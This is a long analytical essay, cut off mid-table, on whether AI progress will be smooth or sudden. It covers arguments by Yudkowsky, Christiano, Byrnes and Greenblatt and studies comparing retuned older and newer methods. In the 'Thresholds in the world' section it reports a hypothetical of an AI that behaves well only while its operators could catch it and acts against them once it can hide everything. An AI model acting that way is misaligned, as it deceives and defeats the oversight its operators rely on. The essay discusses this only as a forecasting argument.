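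Yudkowsky answered that an earlier technique for training deep networks probably wouldn't stand out on such a graph either, but that nobody could reproduce modern results using only the ideas that came before it. He did not think Christiano would disagree. The curve can therefore be smooth even if progress depends on indispensable ideas, as long as they arrive regularly and each gives only a modest gain at first. If new ideas stopped coming, more money might not keep capability on its old trend.

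Recent estimates of yearly efficiency gains are well above Christiano's doubling. Epoch AI suggests that better data may account for most of the progress in software, and that much of the measured gain may come from a few changes that help more at larger scale. Better data fits Christiano's picture of steady improvement reasonably well, but the scale-dependent changes fit it less well because their gains grow with the budget.

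Capability can jump even if every new idea is a modest multiplier, because spending can jump. Suppose a field's largest training run costs $1 million and the compute in such runs grows fivefold a year. A company that suddenly spends $1 billion at the same prices gets a thousand times the compute, which equals 4.3 years of growth. The possible jump shrinks as the largest runs get more expensive. If the largest run already costs $1 billion and the richest participant can pay $10 billion, that participant can gain at most a factor of ten, or 1.4 years of growth.

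A jump of this kind requires available money that nobody has spent yet. This fits poorly with the view that people quickly pay for anything valuable. It can still happen when the value of a larger training run is in doubt, and a new method or one impressive result may then persuade a single company to spend far more than its rivals. On a graph of capability over time, the new method would seem to have caused the whole jump, although most of it came from the larger budget.

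Secrecy can have a similar effect on outside observers. Christiano noted that a private project might put in 20 person-years of work before announcing anything. Outsiders would then see a sudden advance, even if the project's staff had watched it improve gradually. He thought such surprises were already becoming rarer, because a hidden project of any given size matters less as the field grows.

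## The case that new algorithms bring jumps

The opposing view is that steady work on AI can bring uneven results. A new system can be nearly the same as its predecessors and still achieve far more, and there may be a much better algorithm that nobody has found yet. Yudkowsky is the best-known defender of this view. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains learn, has given a different argument for it.

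Researchers usually improve an existing approach, for example by tuning the architecture of a language model. Occasionally they replace it, as when the Transformer displaced the LSTM. Improvement can be slow even if replacement is abrupt, so it matters which of the two an argument is about.

### Precursors with most of the parts

Yudkowsky grants that some weaker AI will come first, but in the 2021 debate he denied that a precursor with 19 of the 20 necessary ideas must have 95% of the later system's ability. He asked which company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's market value. He also knew of no cryptocurrency from a year before Bitcoin that used nearly all of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo added little to existing AI techniques, in his view, yet it broke the trend in Go. He added that the Wright brothers' prototypes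 were not working aeroplanes that flew 80% slower than the final one.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, explained how Christiano would answer. The first flight had no immediate effect on the travel industry. Many people were trying to lower the cost of travelling a mile, and that cost did not suddenly fall when the Wright brothers took off. Hardly anyone was trying to increase the height people could fly. Bitcoin also fits this answer, since it handled very little money in its first year.

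The disagreement is therefore about how weak the first version of a decisive new AI would be. Yudkowsky expects it to improve much faster than early aeroplanes did, because a laboratory with a working artificial brain could make it 100 times as large by using 100 times as many processors. That is plausible for software, but only if the processors exist and nobody has already used them for a weaker version. His argument applies to both the last missing piece of an existing approach and the first working version of a new one.

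### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's main example comes from evolution. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of humans' "brain tech" but nowhere near 10% of the human effect on the world. Natural selection favoured early humans who chipped better hand axes and outwitted one another. It added relatively few genes, but the resulting brains could also learn metallurgy and nuclear physics. He concludes that a small change to a design can bring competence in many fields at once, and that AI researchers may come across such a change.

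The usual objection is Christiano's point that evolution was not selecting for useful work such as science. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, Shulman adds that intelligence is probably less useful to most animals. He cites claims that the correlation between IQ and success at work is 0.6 or more for scientists and doctors but about 0.2 for simple manual labour, and suggests that it could be 0.1 for animals that graze or have no hands. Selection pressure on a trait is proportional to the trait's correlation with reproductive success, so the pressure on intelligence would be a sixth as strong at 0.1 as at 0.6. Intelligence could therefore have grown slowly for a long time and then quickly in humans because the rewards had changed, without any breakthrough in brain design.

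Yudkowsky agreed that progress should look somewhat different when people deliberately aim for general ability, but replied that this only explains away one abrupt case and gives no positive reason to expect smooth progress. His reply is fair, because even if selection for usefulness would have produced weaker general intelligences earlier, the small genetic difference still shows that a modest change in design can have very wide effects.

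It is less clear that the change was a new algorithm. The human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, and Cotra noted that Yudkowsky seemed open to size being the main difference. In that case, the example is about enlarging an existing design and suggests that AI could arrive through more of the same work. Yudkowsky answered that a result can be surprising even if the materials are familiar, as the Wright brothers' aeroplane was.

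The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that culture was a sharp threshold for humans because there was no other intelligent species whose culture they could learn from. Language models have had human writing to learn from since the beginning, so they can't repeat that jump.

### Thresholds in the world

A small difference in ability can also have a large effect because of how the world responds. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that could hide 95% of its activity from its operators. It would have reason to behave well, because they would catch it if it misbehaved. If it became certain that it could hide everything, it could act against them at once.

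Yudkowsky makes a similar point about the economy. Developers can already design a vaccine in a day, and most of the delay comes from testing and approval, so an AI that designs one in an hour would change little. He expects many improvements like this to leave economic output near its old trend until an AI is capable enough to get around the institutions that cause such delays.

Yudkowsky's sharpest example is a nuclear reactor, where the multiplication factor is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If a reactor starts with a thousand neutrons, a factor of 0.999 leaves fewer than one on average after 10,000 generations, while a factor of 1.001 gives about 22 million. Yudkowsky thinks that AI systems that improve themselves may behave the same way, so a tiny change in design could determine whether improvements die out or multiply.

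People who measure the right quantity get some warning before a reactor becomes critical. Below the threshold, one neutron leads to 1/(1 − k) neutrons in total, where k is the multiplication factor. The total is 10 neutrons when k is 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. Enrico Fermi's team used neutron counts to predict when the first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, would become critical. A comparable measure for AI would be how much each generation of systems speeds up work on the next.

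Ngo doubted that AI would cross many sharp thresholds, because people will do whatever parts of a task the AI can't, so an AI that can do 95% of a job is already valuable. Yudkowsky agreed that people would fill the gaps, but expected little economic growth before AI crossed such a threshold, because the human parts of each process would still limit its speed.

None of these threshold arguments requires a new approach, or even a sudden improvement in the old one. The consequences could be abrupt even if the loss fell smoothly along a scaling curve.

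### What historical trends can't rule out

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute questioned the use of historical trends in this debate. Suppose researchers are within reach of an algorithm, unlike any in use today, that could do science as well as people without enormous amounts of compute. Bensinger saw no reason why ships or bridges should have grown more abruptly if such an algorithm exists than if it doesn't. A long list of technologies that improved slowly is therefore only weak evidence against its existence.

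This argument about replacement is right that such an algorithm exists, but forecasters also need to know how likely people are to find it in one step, and history is more informative about that. Shulman replied that the historical record covers all the ideas people have explored so far, including those in computer science. With thousands or millions of people contributing, progress has mostly come from many ideas and rarely from a single enormous one. An algorithm that suddenly gave a huge gain, with no weaker predecessors, would be rare. A forecaster who expects one just as AI begins to speed up its own development has to assume what Shulman called a "separate, additional miracle".

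Bensinger thought that direct evidence about AI should soon outweigh the historical average, but this depends on how strong the evidence is. Suppose a forecaster considers some observation five times as likely if a jump is coming as if it isn't. That observation would raise the probability of a jump from 5% to 21% if the forecaster started with a historical average of 5%, and from 24% to 61% if they started with Sempere's. The choice of historical average therefore still matters a great deal unless the direct evidence is much stronger than this.

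### From early ceilings to a sudden takeoff

Byrnes starts from evidence of slow progress and argues that takeoff will be sudden. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, he estimates how much researchers have improved the core learning algorithm of language models since 2018. He leaves out the Transformer itself and a 2022 correction to the rule for balancing model size against training text, and puts all other gains at less than about tenfold. Mixture-of-experts designs might account for a factor of 3, five other changes for less than 1.5 together, and various newer tricks for 2. These multiply to at most 9, or roughly 30% a year.

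This looks like a reason to expect a slow takeoff, and one reader who commented on the post took similar evidence that way. If better software brings only modest gains, AI systems that do AI research will soon run out of improvements unless they also get much more compute. Byrnes reaches the opposite conclusion in four steps:

1. If an approach needed thousands of person-years of work to reach its potential, the core algorithm of language models should have become far more efficient after 2018.
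2. It became only a little more efficient, so researchers must have come close to the approach's ceiling early, given the data and hardware they had.
3. Researchers will probably come close to the ceiling of the next approach early too.
4. If that ceiling is far above what existing AI can do, ability will rise suddenly when the new approach starts to work.

The reader's conclusion is about improving language models and Byrnes's is about replacing them, so they could both be right. Suppose a new approach can become a thousand times as efficient as its first working version. If its efficiency doubles every year, this takes ten years and outsiders can watch it happen. If researchers find nearly all of the improvement in six months, the approach becomes dominant almost as soon as anyone notices it, and someone who began measuring after those six months would see only the slow progress that followed.

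Byrnes associates the idea of an early ceiling with Christiano. In 2018 Christiano thought it plausible that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the computers, data and ordinary software of 2017, could nearly match the machine learning of 2017 within three years, which is only 60 person-years of work. Unlike Christiano, Byrnes also expects a replacement that is hard to discover.

The second step is the weakest. Progress would also be slow if an approach were far from its ceiling but improvements were hard to find. A new approach might then get stuck in the same way while still weak. Efficiency measurements after 2018 can't distinguish between these explanations. The 2022 correction also shows that a mistake can last for years when the experiments that would reveal it are expensive.

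The estimate is also narrow, because Byrnes excludes better data, methods for handling long texts, optimizations for particular hardware, and new forms of training such as reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Another reader objected that this last change let models do advanced mathematics and programming that had been far beyond them. If so, language models gained important abilities years after their core algorithm had stopped improving quickly.

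The history also contains only one replacement, the move from LSTMs to Transformers, and the Transformer's advantage grew as models became larger. Its full effect took years of rising budgets to appear, whereas Byrnes predicts that a new approach will mature suddenly. He says that the analogy is not strong evidence either way, that he has never trained a language model, and that he did not check whether image recognition progressed differently. But he thinks the next approach will mature faster than language models did, because it will depend less on training data and need so little compute that researchers can test ideas quickly.

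### How much warning a new approach would give

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes says he thinks language models will never reach superintelligence, however much their developers extend them, and that researchers will eventually find a better algorithm, similar to the one in the human cortex. He regards the cortex as a fairly uniform learning algorithm that starts out nearly blank. With no change to its design, the human brain learned to farm, do science and build rockets.

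He guesses that the new algorithm could learn to human level with a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. That would be about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, or 5,000 times less than a run of 10^26 FLOP. If effective compute grows fiftyfold a year, a 5,000-fold gain equals 2.2 years of progress. This conversion understates his claim, because he believes that no amount of compute would let a language model do what the new system could. That would make the change a quality gain in the strict sense.

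Byrnes estimates that going from the point where the new approach first looks impressive to superintelligence would take only 0 to 30 person-years of research and at most two years. The approach would attract little attention or money until it could do something language models can't. Language models learn quickly by imitating human writing, while the new system would have to work out much more for itself. Byrnes thinks that by the time it could compete with them, researchers would have solved most of the hard problems.

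Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, raised the main objection in a comment. He expects incomplete versions of the new algorithm to come first and to be useful if they run on a large enough cluster. He expects somebody to train a system that automates large parts of AI research, using a much bigger machine, more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming computer. Developers could also combine early versions with language models, or train them on human writing, which would make the transition more gradual. On the algorithm's simplicity, he noted that modern language models took many years to develop even though a 30-page guide could explain their core.

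Another commenter argued that evolution keeps a change only if it helps at the time, so the brain's algorithm probably consists of many parts that were each useful when they appeared. Researchers who found some of these parts should then get a partly working system. A third reader pointed out that researchers may find the parts in a different order. Someone who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place, even though engineers developed it through a series of simpler engines.

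Byrnes replied that a partial version may well exist but will do nothing that language models can't already do better. So the more language models can do, the longer a rival can improve without anyone outside the field noticing, and the larger the step will seem when it overtakes them. But better language models could also weaken his premise that they will remain ordinary research tools. If they can find the next approach themselves, the new algorithm will arrive in a world that AI has already changed. In a later conversation, *interview with steven byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, he still expected a qualitatively different next generation of AI.

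Greenblatt gives about a 10% probability to a sudden gain worth at least two years of progress before AI can fully automate AI research, and says that people in AI safety tend to underrate this possibility. He equates two years of progress with roughly a 400-fold increase in effective compute. He gives about a 3% probability to an extreme version, in which a small team with fewer than 32 advanced processors goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has built a powerful AI.

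### Asking how many frames

Yudkowsky asked how many frames the previous best method would need to match EfficientZero. The answer would express an apparent quality gain as a speed gain. He thought a percentage drop in loss from one language model to the next was as uninformative as a ratio of game scores. It would be useful to know, for example, that the old method needed ten times as many examples, or five times as much computation, to reach the same level.

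The conversion may have no answer because, as Rohin Shah pointed out, learning curves for Atari games often level off. If the old method levels off below the new method's score, no number of extra frames will let it catch up. Branwen's estimate of about fourfold avoided this problem by assuming that scores would keep rising in proportion to the number of frames. At the same early stage of play, EfficientZero had reached 190% of the human score and the older program about 50%, a ratio of 3.8. Since learning usually slows down, the true factor could be higher, and Christiano suspected that it was.

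Later work on Atari reported its gain in the units Yudkowsky had asked for. DeepMind's Agent57 had needed nearly 80 billion frames to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games. *Human-Level Atari 200x Faster* describes a successor that did so with about 400 million frames, 200 times fewer. This speed gain in data came from a set of changes to Agent57, so it is not evidence that a single idea can bring a 200-fold gain.

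Yudkowsky also argued that if EfficientZero's fourfold gain was possible because hardly anyone had worked on the problem for two years, the research that leads to the most powerful AI might be just as neglected. Christiano again answered that research close to transformative AI would be far more crowded.

They also found a prediction they disagreed on. Christiano said he would be surprised if a clever innovation helped more than spending four times as much on compute, and that even smaller leaps would surprise him as the field grew. When Yudkowsky asked about the Transformer, Christiano looked up the original results and found that it had exceeded this threshold in translation, with gains of about tenfold for one language pair and a hundredfold for another. Christiano did not expect gains of that size to continue, but Yudkowsky did.

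## Whether older methods catch up when tuned equally

Researchers have given older and newer methods equal tuning budgets in tests of language models, image generators, image classifiers and optimizers. The older method usually closed much of the gap, and sometimes it outperformed the newer one.

### How a small budget favours the cheaper method

Two hypothetical methods are equally good, in that runs with randomly chosen settings give scores with the same normal distribution (a bell curve), but the second method needs ten times as much compute per run. A compute budget that allows 100 runs of the first method allows only 10 of the second, and researchers report the best run of each.

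Let F(v) be the probability that a single run scores at most v. The best of n independent runs then scores at most v with probability F(v)^n. For a normal distribution, the expected best of 10 runs is about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the expected best of 100 runs is about 2.5. So if two equally good methods get 10 and 100 runs, the one with 100 looks better by about one standard deviation. Whatever the shape of the distribution, each of the 110 runs is equally likely to be the best, so the method with 100 runs has a 100/110, or 91%, chance of producing the top score.

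The slower method would still look worse if its average score were half a standard deviation higher. If the two methods were equally good, giving the slower one ten times the budget would bring them level, because it would also get 100 runs. So the faster method has a tenfold speed gain that looks like a quality gain, which is the mechanism Christiano proposed in 2014. The apparent quality gain shrinks slowly as budgets grow, to 0.73 standard deviations with 1,000 runs against 100 and 0.61 with 10,000 against 1,000.

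In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) turned this calculation into a way of reporting results. They replace F(v) with the share of a researcher's trial runs that scored at most v, and plot the expected best score against the number of runs. Researchers can plot this curve without running extra experiments. In one example, they tried 50 settings each for logistic regression (a simple statistical classifier) and a small neural network. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy with fewer than about ten trials, and the neural network did with more. In another, they compared three ways of giving a classifier information about words. One was best with less than two hours of computing, another with between six hours and a day, and the third with ten days.

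Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this estimate of the expected best score is biased and tends to be too low. In reply, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, compared three estimators and found that the two biased ones led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which model was better. The dispute is about the accuracy of the curve, and neither side denies that which model scores best can change with the budget.

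### Retuned language models and image generators

The first large retuning studies date from 2017, and their models were tiny by current standards. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) retested the LSTM, a design from 1997, against two newer networks that had outperformed it in published results. These were the recurrent highway network and NAS, which came from an automated search through thousands of designs. An automatic tuner chose the settings for all three, and a single tuning run could take about 1,500 trials.

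Melis and colleagues measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. On Penn Treebank, a small collection of text, the best earlier LSTM in their comparison had scored 69.0, the highway network 65.4 and the largest NAS model 62.4. After tuning, with 24 million parameters each, the LSTM scored 58.3, NAS 59.7 and the highway network 62.2. The LSTM had moved from last to first, by more than the 1.0 difference they considered reliable. It also won on a second collection of text. On a third, their models did not beat the published highway network, but they had trained for only about a tenth as long.

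The LSTM improved by 10.7 points and the highway network by 3.2. Melis and colleagues thought this was most likely because the highway network's inventors had already tuned it more thoroughly, which is hard to avoid when developing a new design.

The LSTM's recovery came partly from new techniques and partly from more tuning runs, so more runs alone would probably not have produced it a few years earlier. A 2014 LSTM of the same size had a perplexity of 78.4 without two techniques that came into use for these models in 2016. When Melis and colleagues removed either technique from their own best model, its perplexity rose by 5 to 6 points.

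In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) did a similar study of generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to distinguish them from real ones. They compared two versions from the original paper on these networks with five later variants, testing 100 random settings of each on four image collections. Repeating the experiments would take about 6.85 years on one graphics processor. They concluded that most variants can reach similar scores with enough tuning, and that a worse variant can beat a better one if it is given more computation.

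Their best scores differ more than that conclusion suggests. The score measures how much the generated images differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better. On photographs of faces, the better of the two original versions scored 55.0 and the best later variant 30.0. That later variant did much worse than the original on handwritten digits, which is why Lucic and colleagues found no overall winner. But another variant, the Wasserstein GAN, had a better average than the original on all four collections, although its lead on the digits was only 0.1, well within the noise. They also tuned a variational autoencoder, a different kind of image generator, and it remained far behind on all four. Equal tuning removed much of the apparent progress among closely related methods, but some differences remained.

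### Image classifiers

ResNet-50, introduced in 2015, is a convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters. It originally labelled 75.3% of test images correctly on ImageNet, the standard benchmark for image classification. Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (*ResNet strikes back*, 2021) changed only the training procedure and raised its accuracy to 80.4%. Random variation between runs was about 0.1 percentage points.

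The best recipe went through the training images 600 times, against 90 in the original. A shorter recipe, with 100 passes over smaller images, still reached 78.1%, so more than half of the improvement needed little or no extra training compute. It did need techniques that researchers had developed since 2015, such as training on blends of two images. A laboratory in 2015 could therefore have paid for 600 passes but could not have used the full recipe.

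The study also showed that using the same recipe for every network does not tune them equally, because it favours the networks the recipe happens to suit. A vision Transformer, which applies the Transformer to patches of an image, did better with a 300-pass recipe than with the 600-pass one that suited ResNet-50. A larger ResNet gained 0.6 points when Wightman and colleagues strengthened the measures against overfitting.

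Convolutional networks as a family later caught up with vision Transformers. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the vision Transformer, reported that the new model needed two to four times less compute than ResNets to reach the same accuracy. In *Revisiting ResNets* (2021), retrained and rescaled ResNets beat EfficientNets, a newer family of convolutional networks, at every scale tested. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022), a modernised convolutional network matched or beat vision Transformers of similar size, even after training on a larger image collection.

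In the largest test, Smith, Brock and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained convolutional networks on about four billion labelled images, with computing budgets of up to 110,000 processor-core hours (*ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, 2023). The networks matched the published results of vision Transformers with comparable budgets, and the best reached 90.4% accuracy on ImageNet. Many researchers had believed that convolutional networks could compete only on small and moderate datasets.

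By then researchers had redesigned the convolutional networks as well as retuned them, so they were no longer the same networks that the Transformer had beaten. Smith and colleagues also compared their networks with published Transformer results, and those Transformers might have improved with further tuning. Even so, the two- to fourfold advantage reported in 2020 did not show that convolutional networks could improve no further.

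### Optimizers for language models

The most thorough recent comparisons are of optimizers, the rules that turn measured errors into parameter changes. Most language models use AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter separately. Many newer optimizers, including Muon, Soap and Shampoo, treat the parameters of a layer as a matrix and adjust them jointly. Their inventors typically reported training models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as with AdamW.

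Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, first examined the baseline, AdamW. Many earlier papers had taken their AdamW settings from the recipe for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Changing one of these settings, the learning rate (the overall size of each step), made a 100-million-parameter model train up to twice as fast, a gain as large as those claimed for most new optimizers.

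They then tuned AdamW and ten alternatives equally. For each optimizer they varied one setting at a time, kept any value that clearly lowered the loss, and repeated this until nothing helped. To measure speed, they fitted a curve to AdamW's loss and worked out how much more text AdamW would need to match each alternative. None was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. For models with 1.2 billion parameters, the best alternatives' speed fell to 1.1 times AdamW's, and they no longer improved scores on question-answering and reasoning tests. From their fitted curves, they predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at seven billion parameters.

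Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, dispute that the advantage fades as models grow. Researchers choose settings for large models by extrapolating from small ones rather than tuning exhaustively, and the right extrapolation differs between optimizers. Qiu and colleagues derived rules for how the learning rate should change with a network's width and depth, and made weight decay (the pull of parameters towards zero) inversely proportional to width. With these rules, Muon, Soap and Shampoo stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The advantage disappeared quickly when settings did not change with size. When Muon used a scaling rule that works well for AdamW, it was less than 1.1 times as fast as AdamW at the largest size.

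Qiu and colleagues estimate that a 2% change in loss can correspond to about a 40% change in compute. That is as large as the advantage they were trying to measure, so small errors in the settings can greatly affect the comparison.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with the 2025 benchmark, partly supports Qiu's group. The researchers replaced weight decay with a rule that keeps the overall size of each weight matrix fixed. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with this rule was 20–30% faster than AdamW, compared with about 10% with ordinary weight decay, and its lead grew with longer training. So at least part of the fading came from how weight decay behaves as models grow. They also trained an eight-billion-parameter model and got a lower loss than with AdamW, but they chose the settings for both runs by hand,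 so the two were not equally tuned.

In these tests, with equal tuning, the claimed doubling of speed shrinks to a factor between 1.1 and 1.4. If effective compute grows fiftyfold a year, a factor of 2 equals about two months of progress, a factor of 1.4 about one month and a factor of 1.1 nine days. These are all speed gains, and none is large enough to cause a noticeable jump.

### The AlgoPerf competition

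AlgoPerf is a public benchmark that measures how long an optimizer takes to reach a set score on fixed hardware, on tasks ranging from speech recognition to translation. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reported the first competition, which had 18 entries and eight tasks. In one division, each entry got five trials per task, with settings drawn from a range its submitters had specified in advance. The organisers counted the fastest trial, repeated the procedure five times and took the median. The winner, a version of Shampoo, trained about 28% faster on average than a well-tuned relative of AdamW. In the other division, entries got no outside tuning, and only one beat the baseline, by about 8%.

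*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports a second set of results, in which each of 13 entries had to use a single configuration for nine tasks. Schedule-Free AdamW came first, as it had in the no-tuning division of the first competition. The runner-up was nominally AdEMAMix, a newer optimizer that adds a long-term memory of past updates. However, it phased in that memory over 500,000 steps, and no task was expected to last much more than 113,000. The memory hardly affected training, so the runner-up was in effect a well-tuned AdamW. The entry that actually used AdEMAMix came twelfth.

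The organisers also tried 100 settings for each of four optimizers. In the table, the score is the time allowed for a task divided by the time the optimizer needed, averaged over the nine tasks, so higher is better. Some times are extrapolated from runs that had not reached the target. A setting failed if its average score was 0.2 or less.

| Optimizer | Best single setting for all tasks | Best setting for each task | Settings that failed |
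|---|---|---|---|
| NAdamW (a relative of AdamW) | 0.99 | 1.51 | 70% |
| Muon | 0.93 | 1.97 | 71% |
| DiLoCo (AdamW with a second, slower update loop) | 0.79 | 1.28 | 1% |
| AdEMAMix | 0.58 | 1.40 | 85% |

Muon is about 30% better than NAdamW if each task gets its own settings, and slightly worse if all tasks share the same settings. With five trials or fewer, DiLoCo has the best expected result because it rarely fails, although it has the lowest score of the four when tuned for each task. The best-of-n example assumed a bell curve, but real results over random settings can be mostly failures, which makes the ranking depend even more on the budget. Here a small budget hides a real advantage of the newer method, so limited tuning can make progress look smaller than it is as well as larger.

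### SGD and Adam

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest common optimizer, moves each parameter in proportion to its measured effect on the error, with one learning rate for all of them. Researchers had reported that SGD could not train Transformer language models, and used Adam instead, the optimizer on which AdamW is based. If SGD failed however large the budget, Adam would be a quality gain.

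Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, looked for conditions in which SGD works by varying the batch size, the number of text passages the model processes before each update. When they trained a 160-million-parameter model on 1.3 billion tokens of text, well-tuned SGD performed about as well as Adam at a batch size of 64 but much worse at 1,024, where the same text allowed only a sixteenth as many updates. Training for longer at a fixed batch size narrowed the gap, and with small enough batches SGD matched or overtook Adam. SGD also finished ahead in a run with one billion parameters, a batch size of 16 and 850,000 updates. Adam may have been less carefully tuned than SGD in that last comparison, because the study did not use weight decay and fixed one of Adam's settings throughout.

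Adam's speed gain is unusual because Adam saves little or no compute at small batch sizes. As the batch grows, Adam makes more progress per update while SGD hardly does, and only large batches can keep thousands of processors busy at once. The billion-parameter run took five days at about two updates per second. At the same pace and batch size, ten trillion tokens would take almost ten years, and extra processors would help little because each update has so little work to divide. Adam therefore makes it possible to train models that SGD could not train this way within a few months on any budget, even though SGD could in principle reach a similar loss with similar compute.

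### What retuning does not recover

Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rates of LSTMs and Transformers with matching searches, and based their LSTM on the strong version from Melis and colleagues. The Transformer still had a large advantage, which grew with scale. By contrast, the gap between Adam and SGD seemed to stay constant as compute increased. Equal tuning removed most of the apparent progress among recurrent networks in 2017, but it did not bring the LSTM level with the Transformer.

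The evidence supports Christiano's 2014 suggestion for many published improvements, particularly small ones between closely related methods, but supports it less well for progress as a whole. Older methods often caught up with help from later inventions, so a bigger budget at the time would have closed only part of the gap. Researchers also tend to retest claims they already doubt, so the failure rate among retested claims is a poor estimate of the rate among all new methods.

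### Why nobody can run the test at the frontier

Equal tuning takes a lot of compute even for small models. Scoring the first AlgoPerf competition took about 49,000 machine-hours, equivalent to more than five years on one machine with eight graphics processors. Wen and colleagues ran their full search for every optimizer only on models with up to about 500 million parameters, because larger ones would have needed too much compute. A search with 100 full-size runs of 10^26 FLOP would use 10^28 FLOP. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, no single run will use that much for almost three years, and a developer who already had that much compute would have good reason to train a larger model instead.

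Developers therefore tune small models and extrapolate. The largest runs in the 2025 comparison by Wen and colleagues used about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, some 70,000 times less than a run of 10^26. They checked their extrapolated settings with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters, but only for AdamW and only with the smallest amount of text. The prediction was very close, but that does not show that their settings for Muon were equally good, and the later results suggest that Muon had more to gain. Qiu and colleagues checked the settings of all their optimizers by doubling and halving them, though only up to 1.4 billion parameters. They warn that their learning-rate rule may need correction if the model's width changes by more than a factor of ten.

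Inventors have a reason to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, but at the frontier the bias may also favor the older method. A company that has used AdamW for years knows how to set it for very large models and may abandon a new optimizer after a few poorly tuned trials. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI used a variant of Muon for Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, so the method works at that size. It is unknown how much more compute an equally well-tuned AdamW would have needed to reach the same loss, because finding out would take at least one more training run of similar size.

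## Whether new algorithms gain more at larger scale

Comparing two equally tuned methods at one model size measures the gap between them only at that size. If the new method has a steeper scaling curve, the gap will widen in larger models, and the first laboratory to try the method at full size may see a sudden improvement. To find out whether new methods steepen the curve or only shift it, researchers train each method at many sizes and compare the slopes.

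### Early measurements of the slope

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured how error falls as training data grows in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They trained leading models on parts of each dataset, roughly doubling the amount of data each time, and searched for the best model size at every step. Error fell as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent between 0.07 and 0.35 depending on the task. Within a task, better architectures and optimizers lowered the error but left the exponent about the same.

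That result favours the view that new methods only shift the curve. But Hestness and colleagues plotted error against the amount of training data, not compute, and tested no Transformers.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) compared Transformers with LSTMs on passages of 1,024 tokens. Near the start of a passage, an LSTM predicted the next token about as well as a Transformer of the same size. After roughly the first hundred tokens, the LSTM's predictions stopped improving, while the Transformer's kept improving to the end of the passage. An LSTM must compress all earlier tokens into a fixed-size memory, whereas a Transformer can access each one directly. The Transformer's lead therefore widened as the models grew.

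Changes within the Transformer design mattered much less. Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40, and the loss changed by only a few percent.

### LSTMs and Transformers from 2 to 29 million parameters

In one study, Gundlach and colleagues measured the effects of small changes and of the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. They have revised the study since 2025, so older summaries give different numbers.

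For the small changes, they replaced one component at a time in a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, using an older version of each. They retuned the learning rate and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. The largest gain, a factor of 1.87, came from moving the normalization step from after each block of the network to before it. Normalization keeps the numbers inside the network within a steady range. Using AdamW instead of SGD gave a factor of 1.67, a newer way of encoding the order of the tokens gave 1.44, and a newer activation function gave 1.17. Different schedules for lowering the learning rate during training changed the result by less than 5%.

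Multiplying these gains by the gain from replacing the LSTM with an early Transformer gives a predicted efficiency gain of 21.7 times for a modern Transformer over an LSTM, but the measured gain was 7.9 times. For four changes made after 2017, the product was 3.55 and the measured factor was 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that modern components work best together, so an old part does more harm in a modern network than it did in an old one. The size of the shortfall is uncertain, because comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves raises the 1.33 to 2.7. Still, estimates that multiply separately published gains, as Byrnes's does, may be too high.

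One study measured how steeply loss falls with scale by training LSTMs with up to 20 million parameters, and 2017-style and modern Transformers with about 2 million to 29 million. It subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a curve to the remaining loss for each family. The exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the 2017-style Transformer and 0.093 for the modern one.

The two Transformer curves are nearly parallel. If the small difference between their exponents is real, the gain from the post-2017 changes grows by only about 60% when compute grows 100,000-fold. The LSTM's curve is clearly shallower, so the Transformer's advantage over it rises from 7.9-fold at the loose target to 29-fold at the strict one. The loose target is a reducible loss of 3.4 (the loss of 5.3 used for the small changes, minus the irreducible 1.9), and the strict target is a reducible loss of 2.5. This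 advantage roughly doubles each time the LSTM's compute grows tenfold.

Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to the compute used by notable models in later years. The Transformer's advantage is about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels. For 2023, at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, they estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM, which breaks down as follows.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total on a log scale |
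|---|---|---|
| LSTM to 2017-style Transformer | 352 | 72% |
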